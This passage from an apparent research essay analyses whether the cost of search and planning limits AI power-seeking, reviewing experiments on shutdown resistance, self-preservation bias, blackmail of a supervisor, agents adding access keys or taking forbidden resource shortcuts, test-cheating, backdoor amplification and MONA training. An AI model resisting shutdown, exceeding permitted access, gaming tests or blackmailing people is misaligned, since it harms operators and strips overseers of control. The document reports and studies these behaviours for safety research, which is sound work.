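The first row describes a planner with ten options and no guidance, for which the *b*^*d* rule gives a similar result. With a good policy, the amount of search still grows exponentially with the length of the plan, but so slowly that length hardly matters. A planner that can examine 200 partial plans is certain to find the twelve-step plan if its policy gives each correct step a probability of at least 0.8.

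A single unlikely step can undo much of this. If the policy gives eleven of the steps a probability of 0.9 and the twelfth 0.001, the limit rises from 42 to about 38,000. Developers might therefore get a lot of protection by training a planner to avoid one necessary step, such as creating a new account, if no other step can take its place.

An upper limit can show that a strategy is easy to find, but not that it is hard. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower limit, which is smaller by a factor of roughly (*A* − 1) × *d*, where *A* is the largest number of options at any step and *d* is the number of steps. With ten options and twelve steps, that factor is about 108, so the unguided planner in the table has to examine at least 10¹¹ partial plans. A developer would want this kind of guarantee, but it holds only for this search method and policy, and the developer would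 also have to know how likely the policy is to produce the strategy.

If many plans would work, drawing whole plans from the policy can be faster than Levin tree search. The expected number of steps is at most *d* divided by the combined probability of all the working plans. Suppose 1,000 twelve-step plans would give the travel assistant a second account, and each has a probability of one in a million. The limit for Levin tree search is 12 million steps, but drawing plans takes at most 12,000 on average.

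Orseau and colleagues tested their methods on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Sokoban is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard in the worst case as the planning problems Bylander studied. Levin tree search, guided by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, still did about as well as a leading general-purpose planner. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same search to language models, using the model's own probabilities for the next "thought", or reasoning step, as the policy.

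### Value estimates and replanning

In the two-door example, a planner that rated the corridor highly for its three exits sought power as often as a perfect planner, without searching the rooms beyond. A learned value estimate can be higher for such states without any reasoning about power. If past bookings went better when the assistant had more money left, the estimate will be higher for a large budget. Similarly, a chess program can learn that an extra queen is good before it has any plan for using it.

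Such an estimate lets a planner carry out a long strategy that it never planned as a whole. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, give a model of how this works, which they built to infer people's goals from imperfect behavior. Their planner works in a loop:

1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it may examine.
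2. It searches from its current state, favoring states where the cost so far plus the estimated distance to the goal is low.
3. When the budget runs out, it carries out the partial plan that leads to the promising state it selected last.
4. It plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens.

In one of their puzzles, an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach a gem. One simulated agent heads for the gem, finds that it needs another key and goes back for it. Another uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem. It should have collected two more keys first, and it never reaches the gem.

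Now suppose the company scores the travel assistant on five years of savings, and the assistant's value estimate rewards spending power. In one round of planning, the assistant finds that it can ask for a higher spending limit. Some weeks later, it finds that it can ask to keep that limit all year, and after that, to approve its own small purchases. Together these requests remove most of the finance department's control, but the assistant never considered them together. A developer who checked each plan separately would find only a modest request.

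This method can fail, as it did for the agent that wasted its key. An agent whose estimate counts only spending power will likewise reject a step that gives up money now for access later.

Errors in the estimate matter too, because a planner that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one that is overestimated. Suppose ten options are equally good, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest estimate will be about 15 points too high on average, or about 25 points with 100 options. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) examines this bias in language models and cites earlier work in which deeper search with a learned value estimate led to worse decisions. If the estimate overrates holding extra seats, giving the assistant more compute could make it hold more of them, even though they don't help with the booking.

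### Stored routines and subgoals

A planner can also shorten its search by storing a series of actions from an old solution and treating it as one option, called a macro-operator. Suppose a twelve-step plan consists of three four-step routines, such as logging in to a system, filling in a form and sending it for approval. If the planner has stored these three and two others, it chooses from fifteen options instead of ten, but only three times instead of twelve. Checking every sequence of three options takes 3,375 evaluations, compared with 10¹² for every twelve-step plan without the routines. But if the plan it needs uses none of the routines, the five extra options make an exhaustive search about 130 times as long.

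Landmarks also help, by splitting a long search into shorter ones. A landmark is a condition that every successful plan must meet at some point, such as having a manager's approval. If the planner knows what must be true after the fourth and eighth steps, it can do three four-step searches, which take 30,000 evaluations in total. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) similarly starts new searches from intermediate points in the tree.

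Bottleneck states are states that many different routes pass through, like the doorway between two rooms. In an office, having money, login details or administrator rights is often a bottleneck state. A planner that learns to aim for such states on harmless tasks could also use them as subgoals in a power-seeking strategy. Instrumental convergence may therefore reduce the search a planner needs to think of acquiring a resource, as well as making the resource useful. The more tasks a resource helps with, the more often training will teach the planner to aim for it.

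### Recall from text

Language models can learn plans from text instead of discovering them by trial and error. Chess gives a rough measure of how well this can work. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested several systems on 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the system found every move of the solution. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that had learned mainly by predicting text, solved 66.5 percent. AlphaZero's policy network, which had learned by playing millions of games against itself, solved 56.1 percent without search. The comparison isn't exact, because the systems differed in size and training.

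Suppose that, because the travel assistant learned from a story about a machine that copies itself, one in every 1,000 of its candidate plans involves copying its login details. The assistant then has an 18 percent chance of considering the idea at least once in its 200 candidates, no matter how many steps the copying takes.

The assistant may recall an idea and still lack a working plan, because no published text describes which of this company's systems accept a second account or who approves it. If it recalls nine of the twelve steps and must find the other three by trying ten options for each, it still needs up to 1,000 trials. That is far fewer than the 10¹² combinations for all twelve steps, but a company can make each trial risky by logging failed attempts.

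A model may also recall whole patterns of behavior. According to *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, persona-garden-patch's summary of a theory from the AI company Anthropic, later training mostly selects among characters that a model has already learned from text. The theory could explain why, in one experiment, a model trained to cheat on programming tasks also expressed a desire for world domination. Cheating fits the character of a villain, so training the model to cheat also brought out the villain's other traits. If the theory is right, a planner might start proposing power-seeking strategies after training that never involved any.

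### Training in place of search

Board games gave early measurements of how well training can replace search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search during play without weakening the program. This held until the program examined only a single position. At that rate, a program with 100 times the training compute could play as well by examining one position as the original did by examining 225.

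Jones had thought of compute for search as much cheaper than compute for training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests the key difference is that a search has to improve only one move, while training has to improve play in every position. Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. The result would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute, and the player with the highest number won. Jones suggests that more compute may give a player more strategies to choose from, but notes that the similarity could be a coincidence.

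Ruoss and colleagues made this exchange on a much larger scale. They had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, score 15 billion possible moves by searching for 50 milliseconds on each, about 8,864 days of computing in total. They then trained a neural network to predict the scores. The network uses only the current position as input and plays the legal move with the highest predicted score. In fast games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of the test puzzles, although only about 1 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

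Search still helped. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, solved 88.6 percent of the puzzles with its policy network alone and 99.6 percent when it also simulated 400 continuations. Stockfish solved 99.8 percent with 50 milliseconds per move.

Newer networks also play well without search. The Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) plays at grandmaster level with its policy alone, and beat a human player rated above 2100 in all five of their games. But the best programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search. These ratings are on a different scale from the 2895 rating of the network without search.

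Developers can also train language models to search better. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a small model that suggests concepts to guide a larger model's attempts at a problem. Training takes 1,024 attempts by the larger model per problem and the same number of judgments of the results. After training, the system makes one call to the small model per problem, which adds almost no compute.

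*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this amortization, because training happens once and improves every later answer. If the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues plays a billion moves, Stockfish's 8,864 days of search average less than a second per move. A limit on planning compute doesn't cover this earlier search. The travel assistant may examine only 200 candidates, but they can reflect what it learned from millions of attempts in training.

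More search can also make up for a smaller model. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports that a small image generator with enough search can outperform a larger one without search. It also cites a study in which a language model beat one 14 times its size at mathematics by using its compute well. Developers who want to prevent a model from finding a strategy therefore have to consider training and planning compute together.

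### How training finds new strategies

Training reduces the search needed to find a strategy later only if it covers that strategy or a similar one. A network that has learned to predict Stockfish's scores for chess positions is no better at bypassing a finance department. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) gives an early example of how much training it can take to discover strategies from scratch. Simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps, and received no direct reward for using them.

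| Training episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders use objects to change their surroundings |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over obstacles and into the hiders' shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |

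Locking the ramps resembles power-seeking because it takes a resource away from the other side, although here it was simply a good way to win. The hiders learned it in only 10 million more episodes, probably because it helped as soon as the seekers used ramps. The seekers took another 270 million to learn to ride the box. Once the agents had learned a strategy, their policy could carry it out without planning.

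More recent work explains why training finds some strategies and misses others. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 9 million puzzle games. A key usually opens a locked chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the games showed this switch, then trained the models further with reinforcement learning.

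This training compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces the ones that did better than average. The model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. When the switch appeared in one of 23 decisions in the original games, nine of ten runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training even reduced the small chance of switching by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

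Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict before training whether a run would learn to switch, based on the expected number of groups with a successful switch. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning it, and with about 80 the chance was nine in ten. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch, which no run had learned before.

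As a rough illustration, suppose one in 10,000 attempts at a task succeeds by using a power-seeking strategy. With 16 attempts per group, a run would need about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts, to expect 35 of these successes. That is 35 times as many attempts as a planner needs on average to find the strategy once, but the planner could then use what it learned on every later task. The threshold of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters, and it varied with model size and training method.

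How much the model learns from a power-seeking attempt also depends on the difficulty of the task. If every attempt in a group succeeds, none does better than average and the model learns nothing from them. A power-seeking attempt will therefore rarely stand out on an easy task, but a single success can have a large effect on a hard task where ordinary attempts fail.

In a successful run, the model also learned more than the moves it had tried. In one case, it never tried the hammer on one type of obstacle during training, but its chance of switching tools there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general rule to try the other tool after repeated failures. A planner might similarly learn to work around obstacles on harmless tasks and then use the same rule to work around a supervisor's refusal.

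A rare behavior can quickly become common if it earns more reward. Zhang (2026) reports in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that a hidden behavior planted in AI agents rose from at most 0.2 percent of cases to between 40 and 98 percent during ordinary reinforcement learning.

### When training makes power-seeking rarer

Training can also lower the base probability of power-seeking strategies. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of the open language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of its training. They gave each version the same 76 tasks on topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behavior. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained such instrumental reasoning.

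The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. After that, it went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks its answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 16–36% |
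| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. The rate then varied between 34 and 41 percent until it reached 46.1 percent at step 200, so that peak may be partly due to chance. The evidence for the later fall is stronger. The final version showed no instrumental reasoning on 13 tasks where the first version had shown it, and newly showed it on three. In preliminary tests, the rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

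The size of the fall is less certain. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped only from 0.30 to 0.22, so part of the change comes from answers that moved just below the cutoff of 0.5. A second judging model's ratings matched GPT-4o's on 69 percent of answers on average, but on only 55 percent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). If the later versions reasoned at greater length, this limit may have cut off some answers before any instrumental reasoning appeared.

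The study measures what a model writes in response to scenarios about shutdown and deception, not how often a planner would propose power-seeking strategies during ordinary work. The decline still makes sense if such strategies don't help solve mathematics problems. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behavior to the patterns of reasoning that earn reward. If so, more training would make power-seeking strategies harder to find, at least while they don't help with the training tasks.

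### Which strategies spread

Several recent models of training use ideas from evolutionary biology to explain such changes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait varies with success. In the paper's simulations, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait can spread without causing the reward. If the travel assistant's most careful plans happen to hold extra seats, rewarding careful plans could make holding seats more common.

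Training also reinforces a behavior more strongly if it is common at the start. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the reinforcement a behavior gets from each batch of training is proportional to its share of the attempts multiplied by its average advantage in reward. A behavior that appears in 1 percent of attempts therefore gets a tenth as much reinforcement as an equally rewarding one that appears in 10 percent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". This pattern gives developers a reason to make power-seeking strategies rare before reinforcement learning begins.

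Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that if developers spread the same training compute over more varied tasks, training will favor strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward.

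If instrumental convergence holds, many power-seeking strategies are useful across many tasks. Varied training could therefore make planners more likely to propose acquiring extra money or access, whereas training on mathematics alone would do little to encourage this. Developers could counter this effect by penalizing unauthorized access on many different tasks, which would make avoiding it useful across tasks too.

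A low starting probability may not be enough protection if training tasks are varied. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the variety of tasks increases enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by roughly the same factor.

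Evidence from trained language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continued, an OpenAI model increasingly sided with whatever it believed its grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this by teaching versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning what their grader and other authorities supposedly liked, but did not find the effect. This was a single attempt during a training course, but the result agrees with the decline that Alparslan and colleagues found in the same family of models.

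## What do experiments show about deliberation and power-seeking?

If the difficulty of search protects people, an AI model should seek power rarely when it has little time to think and more often when it has more. To test this well, researchers would give one model the same tasks with several thinking budgets, and the tasks would allow a power-seeking strategy that nobody mentions to the model. They would then count how often the model considers the strategy and how often it uses it.

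Experiments need to count both how often a model finds power-seeking strategies and how often it uses the ones it finds, because extra thinking should lead to more power-seeking only if the model would have used the strategies it had missed. Existing experiments tend to measure only part of this. Some vary the thinking time but state the power-seeking option in the question. Others leave the model to find the option itself but keep its thinking time fixed.

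Thinking time is also hard to control. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, but *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing it altered the length of the reasoning only modestly, and hardly at all on arithmetic problems. The setting seems to work as an upper limit, while training determines how much of that limit a model uses.

Higher effort can also change what an agent does. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents on the τ²-bench benchmark reasoned more at higher effort but took about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, they also took more turns. An agent that takes more turns has more chances to come across a password or an unused account, while one that only reasons longer about the same steps may not.

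### Answers to direct questions

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models about being switched off and varied how long they reasoned before answering. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which can answer that it is or isn't okay with being unplugged. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model DeepSeek R1, they either turned reasoning off or requested a specific number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o3 can't skip its reasoning, so they used its low, medium and high settings. They repeated the questions three times at each level.

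As Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 percent. For o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 percent, and for R1 it stayed at about 71 or 72 percent. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to say that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop helping people but also questioned whether this reluctance was real.

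Sonnet 4's answers changed in the direction that the search-cost argument predicts, but search can't be the reason, because both answers are already in the question. Like the OLMo 3 answers about shutdown, these are also statements, not plans that a model found or carried out. Only Sonnet 4 consistently became less willing to accept shutdown, and trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

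We may learn more about search from another experiment by Gema and colleagues, who asked models to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant mathematics or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 80 and 90 percent with long reasoning. In its written reasoning, it tried to use every piece of information in the question. In an office, the same habit could lead an agent to notice an unprotected password that has nothing to do with its task.

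Longer reasoning had the opposite effect in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a candidate that scored up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged the same scores twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended against the switch as the current system but for it as the candidate. More than half of the models did this in over 40 percent of the 1,000 scenarios.

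| Model | Bias with less reasoning | Bias with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% (low effort) | 37.9% (high effort) |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% (reasoning off) | 41.6% (reasoning on) |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% (version without reasoning) | 33.2% (reasoning version) |

The two versions of Qwen3-30B also had different training, so the first two rows are better evidence about the effect of reasoning. Even in those rows, some of the decline may come from models detecting that they are being tested. When the researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell further, to 19.7 percent. Telling the version without reasoning the same thing made almost no difference.

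*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a similar decline for a different kind of misbehavior. An instruction to pursue profit raised the misbehavior rate of OpenAI's o4-mini by about 20 percentage points at low or default reasoning effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. The test was small and preliminary, and models that resisted the instruction at low effort also resisted it at high effort.

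These experiments are evidence against a general rule that less thinking is safer, though they don't measure how hard a strategy is to find. Switching gpt-oss-20b from high to low effort to save compute, for example, would nearly double its bias toward keeping itself in place.

### Resisting shutdown with one command

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a study in which Palisade Research began testing, in 2025, whether models would act to prevent a shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems, which the models had to request one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of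 the time.

Resisting shutdown took very few steps. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the computer's permission to run it. Either action takes one command, and the shutdown warning came just before the model had to act. Even a planner with very little compute could find such a strategy.

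Researchers disagree about why the models behaved this way. Google DeepMind's researchers attribute it to unclear instructions. The user had asked the model to finish the problems, which a shutdown would prevent, and the researchers argue that the model didn't know which request took priority. They ran Gemini 1,000 times with each of several instructions and counted any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply.

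| What the user told Gemini | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked every time for o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. When the researchers asked for a shutdown only after the model had finished its problems, all three models complied every time. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it sometimes interpreted the warning as part of the puzzle. This possibility came up in a third of its noncompliant runs under the first instruction and in 89 percent of those under the second.

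Palisade also tried clearer instructions, with less success. According to Thorstad, asking models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clearer instructions and found them less effective than its own. In a small replication on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's.

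A reader of Google DeepMind's post disagreed that unclear instructions explain the model's behavior. The reader argued that the model was following the logic of instrumental convergence, since a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that a firm instruction only outweighs this logic. The reader doubted that developers could write an instruction against every such strategy, and expected models that reason more to apply the same logic to many more tasks. A reply distinguished this reasoning about one task from a general tendency toward self-preservation, for which the experiment gives little evidence.

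Under both explanations, search cost had almost no effect on the models' behavior, because they found the strategy easily and a few words in their instructions determined whether they used it. The results don't show how models would act in more serious situations, though. Thorstad points out that this is a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions.

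In another experiment that Thorstad describes, a Claude 4 model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. The model had to connect two facts to find this strategy, but the emails supplied both. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the model could preserve its goal in these scenarios only by acting harmfully. Neither this study nor the other self-preservation study that the paper reviews tested slower strategies, such as gathering resources or preventing a shutdown long in advance.

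### Agents doing ordinary work

A test called SysAdmin leaves more for the model to find. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them maintenance, configuration and security tasks. For example, a model setting up remote logins could add its own key and keep access for later. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each, and did this ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. The conditions varied whether the instructions said the model would be shut down for failing too many tests, and whether they said someone would check for shortcuts.

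An AI judge flagged 51 of the tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate of power-seeking ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threat of shutdown didn't raise the rate. The uncorrected rate was 1 percent with only the threat and 2 percent with neither the threat nor the warning.

The models may have failed to find power-seeking strategies or had no inclination to use them. To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges, take on work beyond its tasks and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so the low rates don't come from a judge that misses obvious cases. The runs also show that at least one of the models can act this way when told to.

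But the instruction gave the model both the idea and a reason to act on it, so this check can't show which was missing in the ordinary runs. In a better check, the prompt would mention that an extra key gives later access, without recommending adding one. If models still didn't add the key, they would probably lack the inclination. If many did, the low rates would more likely be due to the difficulty of thinking of it.

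The number of turns models took is weak evidence that search cost matters. Models sought power in 8.7 percent of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. The link remained when the researchers accounted for differences between tasks. However, a model that takes 18 turns has more opportunities to do something it shouldn't, and it is probably struggling, which gives it more reason to try something unusual. The pattern was clear within only some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often appeared confused and treated the visible list of upcoming tasks as permission to start on them.

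Grok 4 Fast is a better example of limited search preventing misbehavior, although the misbehavior was cheating on tests rather than power-seeking. It usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. In 1,576 commands, it never opened the folder with the tests, so it couldn't tailor its work to them as some other models did. But it completed at most 43 percent of its tasks in any experimental condition, while GPT-5.2, which sometimes cheated, completed up to 75 percent.

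The low rates also exclude refusals to stop, which Azarm and colleagues counted separately as resistance to a change of goal. During the runs, they sent the model a security alert with a valid code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40 percent. Opus's stated reason was that the alert was probably an attack because it came as a user message, a concern that is sensible in general but was wrong here. A refusal takes one step and hardly any search, whatever the reason for it.

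All seven models ran at their default reasoning levels, so the study can't show how more reasoning would affect power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues say that collaborators have seen the same model behave differently at different levels, and plan to test whether power-seeking changes too.

### When the official route fails

*Instrumental Choices* comes closer to separating the difficulty of finding a strategy from the inclination to use it. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of credits for a cloud service, and the agent can take some from another team without approval. The instructions don't mention the shortcut, but the agent can find it through the files and tools. In most versions of the tasks, a policy forbids it. Some shortcuts amount to power-seeking,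 and others are related forms of rule-breaking.

The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. When the official procedure worked and the policy clearly banned the shortcut, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, they took it in 37 of 210. The increase fits the value-of-computation argument, since a planner has little reason to look for another route while the ordinary one works. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

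The models that took shortcuts had usually encountered the alternatives already. The researchers confirmed that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits.

When models didn't take a shortcut, it is harder to tell whether they considered one. With the official procedure blocked, the open model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 may have rejected the transfer or never considered it.

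In a follow-up experiment, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. The reminder didn't make the shortcut harder to find, so the models probably still noticed it but more often chose not to use it.

### Consistency over long attempts

An agent that has found a long strategy still has to stick to it. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether models fail in the same way each time. They divided a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the error that comes from differences between attempts. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

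For programming tasks, each test was scored 1 if the program passed and 0 if it failed. An agent that always fails a test has an average squared error of 1, all from bias. An agent that fails one time in ten has an average score of 0.9 and an average squared error of 0.1. Bias contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 of that error and variance contributes 0.09, so the agent's error-incoherence is 90 percent. It makes far fewer errors than the first agent, but its errors are much less consistent.

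Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this result, although models do reason longer about harder questions. Among attempts at the same question, errors were less consistent in the longer half than in the shorter half, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

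Hägele and colleagues suggest that this happens because random differences build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. For example, if the travel assistant misreads a date early in one attempt, all its later choices may differ from those in other attempts. The study doesn't test what causes the effect.

Larger reasoning budgets nevertheless made errors on the science questions slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Both results can hold because one compares attempts at a fixed budget and the other compares budgets. At a fixed budget, an unusually long attempt may be one in which the model kept doubting itself, as Gema and colleagues saw in the longest attempts at logic puzzles. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably make errors more consistent by giving every attempt more room to go back and correct mistakes. Averaging ten independent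 attempts also helps, because it cuts the variance to a tenth and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent may be unable to correct a mistake in these ways once it has sent an email or moved money.

Inconsistency could therefore make long power-seeking strategies fail even after an agent finds them, because a small chance of going off course at each step adds up. Inconsistency would do little to stop a strategy that takes one command. Larger compute budgets might also weaken the protection by improving error correction.

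The evidence for this protection is indirect, because the study measures errors on questions with known answers, not attempts to gain power. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers reward the wrong behavior in training, consistent errors could dominate as models improve.

### Limiting the horizon in training

Developers can limit which consequences an AI is rewarded for in training, rather than how much compute it can use for planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards, but MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it is likely to be. The reward for cheating therefore doesn't reinforce earlier actions that made the cheating possible.

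In one experiment, researchers rewarded a Gemini model for writing correct tests for a program and then for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that even a bad program could pass. With MONA, it wrote better tests, and its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Under both methods, the model tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. MONA worked by removing the incentive to use the strategy, not by making it harder to find.

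Another experiment used a small grid where an agent earns one point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the task when it detects the first box entering the hole. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn a second point, enough to offset up to 100 extra steps. An agent that counts only its next reward gains nothing from blocking the camera. As the researchers lengthened the horizon over which the agent counted rewards, it began to block the camera.

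As with the two doors, we can't tell from the agent's choices on the grid whether a short horizon or a shallow search caused them. The programming experiment is more informative because the model had already tried the cheating strategy.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of attempts on the grid. With MONA and an ideal overseer, the network never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn which actions to approve. The best resulting agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had far less training than the original network, so it may have avoided cheating partly because it lacked skill.

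An agent trained with MONA also won't learn good long-term strategies that its overseer fails to recognize, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a mistake. Cheating can return if the overseer bases its approval on what happens after the action. MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. It could stop training from rewarding the travel assistant for opening a second account that becomes useful weeks later, but not for taking a forbidden action that immediately raises its score.

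## How do stronger models and repeated runs change the cost?

How much compute it takes to find a strategy depends on which planner is searching and when. Developers release new models every few months and run each one many times, so a newer model or repeated runs may find a strategy that a single run can't find today.

### Cheaper computation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the training compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, then fitted this equation:

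*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Among leading models, the quality of the algorithms (*b*) rose by 0.297 a year, and the amount that extra compute helps (*k*) averaged 0.168 across three families of models. The training compute needed for the same ability therefore fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This figure is very uncertain, because estimates from the individual families range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

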